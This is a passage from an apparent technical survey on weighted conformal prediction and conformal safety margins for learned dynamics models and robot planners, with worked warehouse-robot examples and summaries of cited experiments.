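p_i(x) = w(x_i) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

and place the remaining probability,

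p_∞(x) = w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

at infinity. The threshold q(x) is the smallest value at which the cumulative probability reaches 1 − α, and the prediction region contains every outcome whose score is at most q(x). Multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes nothing, so it is enough to know the ratio up to a constant. If all the weights are equal, each score has probability 1/(n+1) and the method becomes ordinary split conformal prediction.

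To see why it works, suppose we know all n + 1 moves and their outcomes, but not which move came from the new policy. If the moves were exchangeable, each would be the new one with probability 1/(n+1). Here, the probability that move i is the new one is proportional to w(x_i), because that is how much more often the new policy makes such a move than the old one. The new move's score is therefore a draw from the weighted distribution of all n + 1 scores, and it is at most the (1 − α)-quantile of that distribution with probability at least 1 − α. We do not know the new score in practice, so we put its weight at infinity. Raising a score that is already above the quantile does not move the quantile, so this substitution does not change whether the new score falls inside the region.

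Suppose the robot's calibration set has 100 moves in the proportions of the table. The errors are all below 8 cm on the smooth floor, from 9 to 20 cm for the eight slow ramp moves, and 24 and 30 cm for the two fast ones. Ordinary conformal prediction at the 90% level uses the 91st smallest error, which is 9 cm. Based on the weighted errors, the resulting region would contain only about 53% of outcomes under the new policy. The weighted threshold is 30 cm for a move on the smooth floor or a slow move on the ramp. For a fast move on the ramp, the probability at infinity is 15/115, or 13%, which exceeds the 10% allowed, so the region is the whole floor. The engineers would need at least 135 calibration moves in the same proportions to get a finite region for fast ramp moves.

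The 90% coverage is still an average over the new policy's moves. With only three kinds of move, calibrating each kind separately would be better, given enough logged moves of each. Weighting is more useful when the shift is in a continuous quantity such as speed, or when there are too many kinds of move to calibrate separately.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They shifted the test distribution by resampling it with known weights, and repeated the experiment with 5,000 random splits. At a nominal coverage of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, while weighting by the true ratio covered 90.8%.

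### When the weights are estimates

The true ratio is rarely known. A common way to estimate it is to train a classifier to distinguish cases drawn under the old policy from cases drawn under the new one. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a case probability h of coming from the new policy, the estimated weight is h/(1 − h). In the wing-noise experiment, weights from logistic regression and from random forests each gave 91.0% coverage. The random forests sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the forests' probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

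Wrong weights are still the right weights for some other target. If the estimate is ŵ, multiplying the old distribution by ŵ and rescaling gives a distribution Q̂, and the weighted region covers at least 1 − α of outcomes drawn from Q̂. The engineer wants coverage under the real target Q. No event's probability differs between Q and Q̂ by more than their total variation distance, so

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂).

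This bound holds if the weights were fixed in advance or fitted on data separate from the calibration set. When the estimated weights average 1 under the old policy, the total variation is half their average absolute error, which is the form of Lei and Candès's earlier bound. If the estimated share of ramp moves under the new policy is 40%, the true share is 50%, and the estimate is otherwise correct, the total variation is 0.1 and a nominal 90% region could cover as little as 80%.

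The bound is for the worst case, in which the missing 10% of ramp moves are the ones the region fails to cover. Lei and Candès also prove that, with large samples, coverage is approximately right if either the weights or the predicted quantiles are accurate. A model that predicts the correct quantiles at every state and action needs almost no correction, so poor weights do little harm. Weighting matters most when the model is wrong in places the old policy seldom visited, where the log also gives the least information about the model's errors.

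### An experiment on a robot arm

Mittal and Gupta tested weighting on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts image features instead of positions. A frozen vision network called DINOv2 turns each camera frame into a grid of feature vectors, and DINO-WM predicts the next grid from earlier frames and the robot's action. Mittal and Gupta used a released version of DINO-WM without retraining it. They took 192 one-step transitions from 15 recorded episodes in which a Franka robot arm picked up, pushed or folded objects. The nonconformity score is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual features of the next frame.

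Mittal and Gupta ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved and rescaled the ranks to a number g between −1 and 1. The model predicted large movements less accurately, with a correlation of 0.80 between g and the score. They drew calibration cases with probability proportional to e^(−λg), which favours small movements, and test cases with probability proportional to e^(λg), which favours large ones. At λ = 1.5 the true weights range from 0.05 to 20. Each of the 50 repetitions used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws. The table shows coverage at a nominal 90%.

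| λ | Unweighted | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned | Effective sample size, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 | 191 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 | 125 |

Coverage fell from 90.2% to 55.0% with the same model and the same set of transitions. At a nominal 80%, the unweighted regions covered only 31.6% at the strongest shift. The learned weights restored coverage at every level but made the regions wider. At λ = 1.5 and a nominal 90%, the average threshold rose from 0.94 without weights to 1.28 with them, close to the pool's largest score of 1.46.

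The preprint deploys no new policy. It reweights and resamples the same 192 recorded transitions, so every movement that the test required was available for calibration. The weights were also easy to learn, because the logarithm of the true ratio is a linear function of g, as logistic regression assumes, and the classifier received g as its only input. Comparing policies from camera images would be much harder. The experiment confirms that the correction works when its assumptions hold and shows how large the loss can be without it, but it does not show that the weights can be estimated for a real change of controller.

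The guarantee is also one-step and marginal, as Mittal and Gupta say. It covers a single prediction from a real state that the new policy reaches, averaged over all such states, but not the later steps of a simulated rollout. A guarantee for a whole run would need a ratio for the whole run.

Mittal and Gupta also bound the coverage loss by how far the classifier's log loss exceeds its lowest possible value. This bound would be convenient because classifiers are usually trained on log loss, but at λ = 1.5 it guarantees only 66.5% coverage. The total variation between the real and implied targets was 0.9%, which guarantees 89.1% coverage. They could calculate the total variation exactly because they had created both distributions.

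### Effective sample size and clipping

Unequal weights make a calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted errors decide the threshold. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(x_n)²).

The effective sample size, n_eff, is about 19 for the warehouse robot's 100 moves, because the two fast ramp moves carry 30% of the total weight. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, it falls from 500 to 73 at the strongest shift. A smaller n_eff doesn't affect the guarantee of 90% coverage on average, but it makes any one calibration set more likely to give coverage far from 90%. In the wing-noise experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues found that weighted coverage varied about as much as unweighted coverage with n_eff calibration cases.

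However, coverage can vary more than the effective sample size implies. With 73 equally weighted cases, the standard deviation of coverage would be about 3.5 percentage points, but the confidence intervals that Mittal and Gupta report imply nearly 5 points at λ = 1.5, compared with 1.4 points without a shift. This is probably because the formula for effective sample size doesn't include the scores. In Mittal and Gupta's data, the largest errors have the largest weights, and these errors determine a 90% threshold.

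Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, makes this precise by bounding the coverage obtained from the one calibration set an engineer has. In the worst case, the effective number of calibration cases is n divided by the average weight over the α-share of target cases with the largest weights. For Mittal and Gupta's strongest shift, that average is about 18, so 500 draws could give as few as 27 effective cases. For other shifts, this measure gives a much larger effective number than dividing by the largest weight does. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the target population. The largest weight is 21, but the average over the top 5% is 5.2. An engineer can use the bound to choose a stricter level at which the region has, say, a 95% chance of reaching the desired coverage.

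Clipping caps extreme weights at a chosen maximum. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, capping the learned weights at 5 raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage from 90.9% to 83.8%. The capped weights correspond to a target policy that makes fewer large movements than the real one, and the total variation between the implied and real targets rose from 0.9% to 18.7%. At λ = 1, the same cap lowered coverage by only one point. Clipping can still be worthwhile if the engineer accounts for the bias. Pournaderi shows how to choose the cap before seeing any outcomes and then widen the region enough to keep the guarantee.

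### Choosing among twenty plans

So far the new policy has been a fixed rule, and the only problem has been that it visits different states and actions. A planner that uses the model also chooses plans by their predicted value, which favours plans that the model overestimates. Suppose the planner compares 20 plans that would all earn the same reward in reality. The model's errors on them are independent, and each plan's overestimation stays within the same bound with probability 95%. Because the true values are equal, the plan with the highest predicted value is the one the model overestimates most. The bound therefore holds for the chosen plan only if it holds for all 20, which has probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

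If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the 95% bound is 1.64σ, but the chosen plan is overestimated by 1.87σ on average. A 95% bound for the chosen plan would have to be 2.80σ. These figures assume that all the plans have equal value, which is an extreme case. If one plan were better than the others by many times σ, the planner would pick it regardless of the errors, and the original bound would hold about 95% of the time.

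*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) reports both situations in planners built on DINO-WM and a similar model. The planners used the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the ten with the lowest predicted cost, and samples again near those, for 30 rounds. The cost is the distance in feature space between the predicted final image and a goal image. In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the model was fairly accurate, and most failures occurred because the search missed a good plan. In 17 of 20 failures on the development tasks, the model gave a known solution a lower cost than any of the 900 recorded candidates.

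In Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the failures came from bad predictions. The cost function ranked a successful plan ahead of a failed one 94% of the time when computed on real outcomes, but 54% of the time, little better than chance, when computed on the model's predictions. Executing the average of the 30 most similar demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. Jia and colleagues explain this with the same selection effect as in the twenty-plan example. If N candidates have similar real value and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). This formula gives an overestimation of 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000.

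The errors can be systematic. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated on the historical data, but the treatment it recommends has no benefit. The model fits a straight line to data that are sparse at one end, and the treatment it predicts to be best lies at that end.

A useful guarantee would apply to the plans that the planner selects. *Confidence on the Focal* calls this selection-conditional coverage: *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines it as coverage given that a rule, which may itself depend on the data, has picked the case. Weighting can provide a version of it for the 20 plans if the planner draws them independently from a fixed sampler. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, give the formula needed, although they study how to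 choose among the outputs of a language model. The largest of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 has density n yⁿ⁻¹. Let F be the fraction of plans from the sampler that have a lower predicted value than a given plan. The chosen plan is then more likely than a single random draw by the factor

w = n Fⁿ⁻¹.

For 20 plans, the weight is 20 at the top of the ranking and almost zero in the middle. An engineer can estimate F by drawing many plans and scoring them with the model, without running them. The calibration set must consist of real runs, held out from model training, in which the robot carried out one random plan from the same sampler. Weighted conformal prediction then covers the outcome of the chosen plan with the stated probability, averaged over situations. After weighting, 1,000 runs count as about 98, and a top-ranked plan gets a finite region at the 95% level only with about 380 runs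 or more.

Another option is to make the bound hold for all the candidates at once. If each of the 20 bounds fails with probability at most 0.25%, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%, whatever rule the planner uses and however the errors depend on each other. This takes at least 399 calibration runs. For the 640 candidates per round in Kim and colleagues' parking system, it would take 12,799. This again requires each candidate to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and candidates are not exchangeable with them when the planner keeps moving its search towards plans with high predicted values.

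### Actions missing from the log

Weighting can only change how much each logged error counts. If the behaviour policy never drove fast on the ramp, there is no error to weight, and computing the ratio for that move requires dividing by zero. Weighted conformal prediction therefore assumes that the new policy never does anything that had zero probability under the behaviour policy. *KMM-CP* (2026) states this as a condition of the coverage theorem. With the true ratio, the guarantee holds without this condition, but only trivially. Lei and Candès note that an infinite weight produces an infinite interval, which always contains the outcome.

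The failure is harder to see with estimated weights. A classifier with capped probabilities gives every move a finite weight, so the method may return an ordinary-looking region for a move that nobody has recorded. Suppose 30% of the new policy's moves are unrecorded, and the weights are right for the other 70%. The region could miss every outcome of the unrecorded moves, and coverage would then be 0.7 × 90%, or 63%.

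Two deterministic controllers with continuous actions almost never choose the same action in the same state, so a log from one usually has no overlap with the other. Adding random noise to the logged actions creates overlap, but there may be too little to be useful. Suppose both policies add normal noise with the same standard deviation, and their average actions differ by k standard deviations. Weighting n logged actions by the ratio of the two policies' densities then gives an effective sample size of about n/e^(k²), which is 37% of n when k is 1 and 2% when k is 2. The actions in the Franka recordings have seven components, and shifting each by one standard deviation would reduce the effective sample size to about n/1,100. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited use of conformal prediction under distribution shift to the difficulty of evaluating such ratios, especially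 in high-dimensional spaces.

A planner with an optimizer makes this worse because it searches for unusual actions. After 30 rounds of the cross-entropy method, the chosen plan may combine actions that no logged run contains, and the weight n Fⁿ⁻¹ no longer applies because the sampler changed after every round. The weights would stay usable if the planner were limited to plans that a known sampler could have produced and that the robot has tried often enough, but this would also prevent the planner from finding anything new.

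Ordinary weighting also requires that the calibration data did not help choose the new policy. An agent violates this requirement when it trains a model on all its past moves and then plans with that model. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift and study it in protein design, where a model trained on measured proteins proposes the next one to test. Their weights depend on the data set. For every possible outcome of the new case, the algorithm computes how likely the design procedure would have been to propose each protein if trained on all the other cases. The guarantee holds for any prediction algorithm, but it requires access to these probabilities and overlap between the old and new cases.

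Weighting also fails when other people or robots react to the new policy, because the same state and action can then lead to different outcomes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) bounds how much a policy update can change the surroundings, then adds that bound to the old policy's conformal radius to get a safe radius for the next policy. This requires no likelihood ratio, but the guarantee depends on the bound being valid.

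The remaining option is to run the new policy and calibrate again. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) freezes the model and the controller, runs them on 100 new groups of cases, and uses the prediction errors to build a 95% interval for the next group. Because the calibration data come from the policy that will be in use, the interval needs no weights or assumption about overlap, and the measured errors already include the selection effect. However, someone has to run the policy before knowing how far to trust the model's predictions for it, and has to collect new groups after every update.

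## Conformal error bounds inside a model predictive controller

A robot can use a conformal region to choose its next move by accepting only actions that are safe for every outcome in the region. A model predictive controller chooses each move by using a model to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps, subject to constraints such as avoiding collisions. It carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again.

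Constraint tightening adds a margin to each constraint to allow for errors in the controller's model. If the predicted position of the warehouse robot is never wrong by more than q, the real robot won't run into a shelf as long as its predicted path stays at least q from every shelf. More generally, if a constraint has the form c(x) ≥ 0 and c changes by at most L when the state changes by one unit, the controller requires c(x̂) ≥ Lq at the predicted state x̂. For the distance to a shelf, L is 1.

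The margin reduces the space the robot can use. If the robot has 20 cm to spare on each side of an aisle, a q of 15 cm leaves it 5 cm, and a q of 25 cm closes the aisle. When the margins close every route, the controller has no feasible plan.

### One margin per step or one for the whole path

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal margins to steer a robot around other agents, such as pedestrians. The method assumes the robot's dynamics are known and works with any predictor of the pedestrians' motion. For each recorded trajectory in a calibration set, it measures the distance between the forecast and actual positions at every future step. The margin for each step is a conformal quantile of that step's distances across the calibration set.

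The robot needs all the margins to hold at once. For a path of T steps and a total failure probability δ, Lindemann and colleagues calibrate each step at a failure probability of δ/T. These probabilities add up to δ, so the chance that at least one margin fails is at most δ. This is the union bound, the same argument that covered all 20 candidate plans.

Splitting a total failure probability of 10% equally over 20 steps gives each step 0.5%. The margin at each step is then the ⌈0.995(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the errors at that step, where n is the number of calibration trajectories. This rank exceeds n unless n is at least 199, and when n is exactly 199, the margin is the largest error. For normal errors with plenty of data, the margin is 2.81 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 for a single step at 10%.

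The alternative is to give each trajectory one score, its largest error after dividing each error by a typical size for its step. Kim and colleagues did this for their parking system. With one score per trajectory, nine calibration trajectories are enough for a finite 90% bound. How much tighter the margins become depends on how the errors at different steps are related. If they are independent, the margins barely tighten, because 20 margins that each hold with probability 99.5% all hold with probability 0.995²⁰, or 90.5%, and the union bound already guarantees 90%.

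The fleet of drifting robots is the opposite case. If each robot's drift is constant and has a standard deviation of 1 cm per step across the fleet, the position after 20 steps has a standard deviation of 20 cm. The union bound then gives a margin of 56 cm, while the whole-path score gives 33 cm. Each robot leaves either every region or none, so the wider margins contain 99.5% of paths when the designer asked for 90%. The whole-path score needs typical error sizes estimated from separate data. Without them, the error at the last step determines the score, and the 33 cm margin applies from the first step, where 1.6 cm would be enough.

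Lindemann and colleagues prove two versions of their bound. The first covers all the forecasts made at the start, for a robot that carries out its whole plan without updating it. They acknowledge that this version is conservative and may leave no feasible plan, because distant forecasts are inaccurate. The second covers the one-step forecast made at each step. A controller that replans at every step needs only the second version, because it follows each plan for a single step, but it still has to find a feasible plan each time.

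Their guarantee also assumes that the robot's movements do not affect how the pedestrians behave. The forecast errors then have the same distribution under any controller, as customer demand did in the grocery experiments. The error distribution of a model of the robot's own motion, however, can change with the controller.

### Safe planning from camera images

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a learned dynamics model in *Pixels to Proofs*. Their controller, SLS², works from camera images, but its model predicts latent states instead of images, like the models that Berger and colleagues tested. In the three tasks with safety constraints, the latent state has 10 or 24 numbers, and half of them record the change since the previous image. The method has four parts.

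1. **Error ellipsoid.** For each calibration transition, compute the residual e = s′ − f(s, a), the gap between the real and predicted latent states. A covariance matrix Σ(s, a) describes how large the errors tend to be in each direction. The nonconformity score is eᵀΣ⁻¹e, and its conformal quantile q, taken at level δ/T, sets the size of the ellipsoid.
2. **Reachable tube.** A technique called system level synthesis chooses the planned path together with feedback corrections. It works out how an error at one step carries into later steps and adds up the effects. The result is a tube around the path.
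3. **Safety classifier.** A small network gives high scores to latent states that satisfy the constraint. Held-out images that violate the constraint determine a threshold η that few violating images exceed. The plan must keep the score above η throughout the tube.
4. **In-domain region.** Another ellipsoid contains 90% of the calibration states, and the tube may not leave it.

Feedback keeps the tube narrow. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 2 cm in one dimension. Without corrections, the deviation can reach 20 cm after ten steps. If the controller removes half of the existing deviation at every step, the deviation stays below 2 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 4 cm.

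Under several conditions, the main theorem guarantees that the real latent states stay in the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. One condition is that the ellipsoids used in planning contain those at the states the robot actually reaches. This holds automatically in two of the tasks, where Σ is constant, but not in the third. The proof also treats the learned dynamics as linear near the planned path, and the planning problem includes no margin for the resulting error. Even inside the tube, safety depends on the classifier. Its guarantee is an average over randomly generated violating images, whereas the planner searches for states that the classifier accepts.

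Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in simulation with 35 random start and goal pairs per task. In Reacher, a two-joint arm must avoid folding back on itself. In Cube, an arm must move a block without raising its gripper above 9 cm. In Rope, two arms must carry a rope over a bump. The middle column gives results for a controller that keeps the classifier and the in-domain region but has no tube.

| Task | SLS²: safe | No tube: safe | No constraints: safe | SLS²: safe and reached goal | No tube: safe and reached goal |
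|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% | 94% | 28% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 54% | 89% | 61% |

The Cube and Rope results are good evidence that the tube makes the controller safer. The in-domain region did little by itself, since removing it from the controller without a tube changed the safety rate from 31% to 25% on Cube and from 69% to 78% on Rope. A safety filter that replaces actions predicted to lead to failure matched SLS² on Reacher, but was safe in none of the Cube trials and 37% of the Rope trials.

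The tube made the controller more cautious on Rope, where it reached the goal in 89% of trials, compared with 100% for the planner without constraints. The tube added at most 9% to the planning time, which was between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step. There were no violations in 35 trials, but the true violation rate could still be about 8%. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but used the planner without the safety constraints.

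The measured safety is much better than the theorem guarantees. For Rope, the conformal level was α = 0.4. If that is the failure probability for a whole ten-step plan, the guarantee is only 60%. If it applies to each step, the union bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers one plan carried out to its end, while the controller replans after every action. With a 10% failure probability over ten steps, each step can fail with probability 1%, so the union bound guarantees only 50% over a 50-step task. Nath and colleagues show examples of real trajectories inside their tubes but do not report how often the trajectories stayed inside.

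Nath and colleagues write that the conformal guarantee "assumes that closed-loop residual scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores," which is its most important condition. The calibration transitions came from controllers other than SLS², namely a trained expert for Reacher, a planner with access to the true state for Cube and random smooth movements for Rope. Nath and colleagues argue that these transitions resemble the ones SLS² encounters, and they use the in-domain region to keep SLS² close to the calibration data.

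That region limits which states the controller visits but not how often it visits them. The warehouse ramp was in the log and would count as in-domain, yet coverage fell to 72% when a planner made half its moves there. The region also doesn't restrict actions, so the controller may still choose unusual ones within it. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix they come from the same expert runs used to train the models. If the model was trained on these transitions, its residuals on them and the resulting ellipsoids would be too small.

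### Calibrating on whole planning problems

Even if an engineer calibrates on runs of the same controller, adding the margin changes the controller's behavior and can lead it to choose routes for which the margin is too small. Suppose the warehouse robot usually takes an aisle with 15 cm to spare on each side, where its model is wrong by up to 20 cm. Calibration gives a margin of 20 cm, so the controller rules out the aisle and sends the robot over the ramp, where the errors reach 50 cm.

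Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, avoid this by calibrating on whole planning problems. A problem M consists of a map, a start, a goal and a time limit, and the method assumes that problems are independent draws from one distribution. The score of a problem is

R(M) is the largest distance between the predicted and real states, over all time steps and all plans that solve M according to the model.

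The margin q is the conformal quantile of these scores. The planner enlarges every obstacle by q, shrinks the goal region by q, and then searches for a plan.

This correctly handles plans that depend on the margin. Any plan that satisfies the tightened constraints also satisfies the original ones under the model, so it was already in the set of plans over which the score took the maximum, and that set does not depend on q. In the warehouse, the set includes the aisle and the ramp from the start, so calibration gives a 50 cm margin whichever route the robot takes later. However, the worst route sets the margin for every route. A third route with 20 cm errors and 40 cm of clearance would be safe, but the 50 cm margin rules it out.

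Computing the exact score would require running every possible plan, so Natraj and colleagues approximate it with ten plans per problem. They use a rapidly exploring random tree, a planner that grows random branches of feasible motion until one reaches the goal. The ten plans solve the problem without a margin, so they may miss routes that the robot takes once the margin is added. If the planner uses the ramp in only 5% of its plans for the original problem, all ten avoid it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The margin may then close the aisle and force the robot onto the ramp, where its errors were never measured. The theorem holds for the exact score, but the paper does not bound the error of the approximation.

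The experiments used two simulated vehicles, with 100 calibration problems and 100 test problems for each version. One was a car that drove 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted. The other was a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, with random disturbances and a neural network as its model. Natraj and colleagues varied the target probability from 30% to 90%, and the share of plans that succeeded was always above the target. For the quadrotor, this share rose from about 80% at a target of 30% to 100% at a target of 90%, compared with about 55% for plans made without a margin. The surplus is large at low targets partly because the score is the worst of ten plans and a single plan usually does better, and partly because a vehicle can stray further than q from its predicted path without hitting anything.

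These percentages include only problems for which the planner found a plan. The guarantee averages over all problems, so it permits a higher failure rate among executed plans. If the planner finds a plan for half the problems, a 10% failure probability over all problems could mean that 20% of executed plans fail.

In the car experiment, this selection probably made the results look more conservative. The real car turns exactly as predicted but covers only a fraction 1 − β of each predicted move, so its position error is β times the predicted distance from the start. Doubling β doubles both the calibration errors and the margin, so coverage would not change if the test plans stayed the same. Natraj and colleagues found that coverage rose with β and attribute this to the larger margin. More likely, the larger margin left mostly easier problems, with nearer goals, among those counted. At β =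 0.2, a plan that ends 20 units from the start has an error of 4 units, and a margin of that size shrinks the goal region's radius from 5 to 1.

Such errors build up because the vehicle carries out the whole plan without feedback. Replanning along the way would reduce them, but each new plan would start from a state that depended on earlier plans, so the planning problems would no longer be independent draws from the calibration distribution.

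### Giving nearby errors more weight

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) makes the margin depend on how close the plan is to the calibration data. Its controller also uses error ellipsoids and system level synthesis, but it recalculates the conformal threshold for every planned state and action. A calibration case at distance d from the planned one gets weight ρᵈ, where ρ is between 0 and 1, and the planned case gets weight 1. The threshold comes from the weighted quantile described in the previous section.

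These weights rest on the assumption that the model makes similar errors in similar situations, and unlike likelihood ratios, they do not restore exact coverage. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the total variation distance between the score distributions at two points is at most ε times the distance between the points, though ε is unknown in practice. The loss of coverage at a planned point is then at most about 2ε times the weighted average distance to the calibration cases. The bound for the whole tube includes a loss of the same form plus a term that grows with the tube's width. If ε is 0.01 and the relevant cases are one unit away, the distance-based loss can reach about 2% per step, or 30% over 15 steps.

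As the plan moves away from the data, more of the total weight goes to the planned case, whose score is treated as infinite. The experiments used a failure probability of 0.1/15 per step, or 1 in 150, so the calibration weights must add up to at least 149 for the threshold to be finite. With 2,250 calibration cases all at the same distance and ρ = 0.5, for example, the threshold becomes infinite beyond a distance of about 3.9. Up to that distance, the ellipsoid is no larger than needed to contain the worst logged error. The weights can indicate that a plan is far from the data but give no information about how the robot will behave there.

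An experiment with a simulated car shows this limitation. Srinivasan and colleagues changed the steering in a region that the training data did not cover, so the car turned towards an obstacle. The first prediction errors there fell outside the ellipsoids. The controller added each new observation to its calibration set, and the errors gradually came back inside. This happened faster with smaller initial calibration sets, presumably because fewer old errors diluted the new ones. Srinivasan and colleagues note that adding observations from the current run may violate the independence that their theorem assumes.

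The margins reduced failures, though each comparison had only ten runs. In the hardest car task, the start and goal lay in two familiar areas with an unfamiliar one between them. The controller failed twice without margins, once with equal margins in all directions, and never with ellipsoids. The average closest distance to the obstacle rose from 1.32 m without margins to 1.46 m with ellipsoids. A simulated quadcopter succeeded in four runs without margins and eight with ellipsoids. One of the two failures with ellipsoids was a numerical problem that caused no collision. The margins increased planning time per step from 54 to 130 milliseconds for the car and from 63 to 222 milliseconds for the quadcopter.

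Srinivasan and colleagues also show that replanning weakens the guarantee, because each new plan adds the failure probability of its first step to the total. Even with no loss of coverage, a probability of 1 in 150 per step adds up to 10% after 15 plans, 33% after 50 and 100% after 150. A longer mission therefore needs a lower failure probability at every step, which requires more calibration data.

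### Adjusting the level online

A controller can also give up on exchangeability and correct its margins as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed changing the failure level after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target failure rate, α_t is the level used at step t, and γ is a step size. The error err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045, which widens the next region, while a hit raises it by 0.005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

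The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps,

average of err_t − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The level stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because a level of 0 or less gives a region that contains everything and never misses, while a level of 1 or more gives an empty region that always misses. The right-hand side therefore shrinks to zero as T grows. Starting from α₁ = 0.1, the failure rate over 1,000 steps must lie between 8.1% and 10.3%. Over 20 steps, the bound allows any rate from 0% to 25%.

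The argument makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even when the controller reacts to the changing margins and takes the robot somewhere new, which violates the exchangeability assumption of SLS². But the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time, and the misses can all come at the worst moments.

Suppose the warehouse robot gets its thresholds from a fixed set of smooth-floor errors. Every 30 moves it drives onto the ramp, where its errors are larger than any in that set, and it never misses elsewhere. The level is 0.1 when it arrives, and three misses in a row lower it to 0.055, 0.01 and −0.035. For the next eight steps, the region is the whole floor and the controller cannot find a safe plan. After 27 hits the level is back at 0.1, and the robot returns to the ramp. The long-run failure rate is exactly 10%, as promised, but every visit to the ramp begins with three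 misses. The long-run guarantee does not help if the first miss is a serious collision.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) builds this update into a model predictive controller that avoids moving agents. The controller keeps a separate level for each forecast length and updates it when the outcome of an earlier forecast arrives. A forecast five steps ahead therefore cannot correct the margins until five steps after it is made. The safety guarantee is an average over time, so it does not bound the risk at any particular step.

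### Margins that depend on the ground

The robot in the last example would do better if it recognized the ramp before driving onto it. OCULAR, the method in Marques and Berenson's *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), uses camera images to do this. It takes an image in which software has labelled each pixel by class, such as type of surface, and projects it onto a map of the ground ahead. A neural network compresses the map into six numbers. A decision tree then divides the possible combinations of velocity, action and ground into groups with similar prediction errors, and each group gets its own conformal threshold.

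This method calibrates each group separately, as the fix for the ramp example did, but it learns the groups from data. It uses one part of the data to determine the groups and another to set the thresholds, so coverage is at least 1 − α in every group. Because the groups do not depend on the robot's position on a particular map, the calibration data can come from other places, as long as the new place follows the same rules. For example, ice must be equally slippery everywhere, and the calibration data must include some ice.

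Marques and Berenson tested OCULAR on a simulated robot that speeds up and slows down in two dimensions. Part of each map was slippery, which amplified the robot's motion in a way its model did not include. The table gives the range over four maps at a nominal coverage of 90%. Size is the median volume of the region relative to the smallest region that could reach 90% coverage if the model's own prediction were rescaled.

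| Calibration | Uses data from the test map | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Size, normal | Size, slippery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 89.9–90.0% | 6.4% | 0.99–1.00 | 0.02 |
| One threshold | Yes | 100% | 61.8–71.6% | 40.5–53.3 | 0.67–0.89 |
| LUCCa, an earlier method with groups based on position | Yes | 90.6–91.4% | 93.4–93.9% | 1.06–1.11 | 1.11–1.14 |
| OCULAR | No | 90.5–91.2% | 91.0–93.8% | 1.00–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 |

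A single threshold here gives regions that are at least 40 times larger than necessary on normal ground and miss about a third of the outcomes on slippery ground. A planner using it would keep too far from obstacles on normal ground and drive too close to them on slippery ground. OCULAR does about as well as LUCCa without any data from the test map.

The test states, like the calibration states, came from a regular grid rather than from a planner choosing its own route. As with any method of calibrating each group separately, a planner can spend more time on slippery ground without lowering the coverage there, as long as it doesn't change the mix of speeds and actions within a group. The camera also has to detect whatever makes the ground slippery. If wet and dry concrete get the same label, the method treats them as the same surface and can distinguish their errors only by speed and action.

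The guarantee covers one step. To plan further ahead, OCULAR estimates what the camera would see from each future position and enlarges the predicted region accordingly. Marques and Berenson make no theoretical claim about the safety of these longer plans.

Extending the guarantee with a union bound would take much more data. In these experiments, the tree used 70% of the data to form groups of at least 300 cases, so the smallest groups would have about 130 calibration cases. That is enough for a 90% region at one step. For a 20-step plan with a total failure probability of 10%, each group would need at least 199 calibration cases for a finite margin, so the margin in the smallest groups would be infinite.

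## Predicting the outcome of one decision under a new policy

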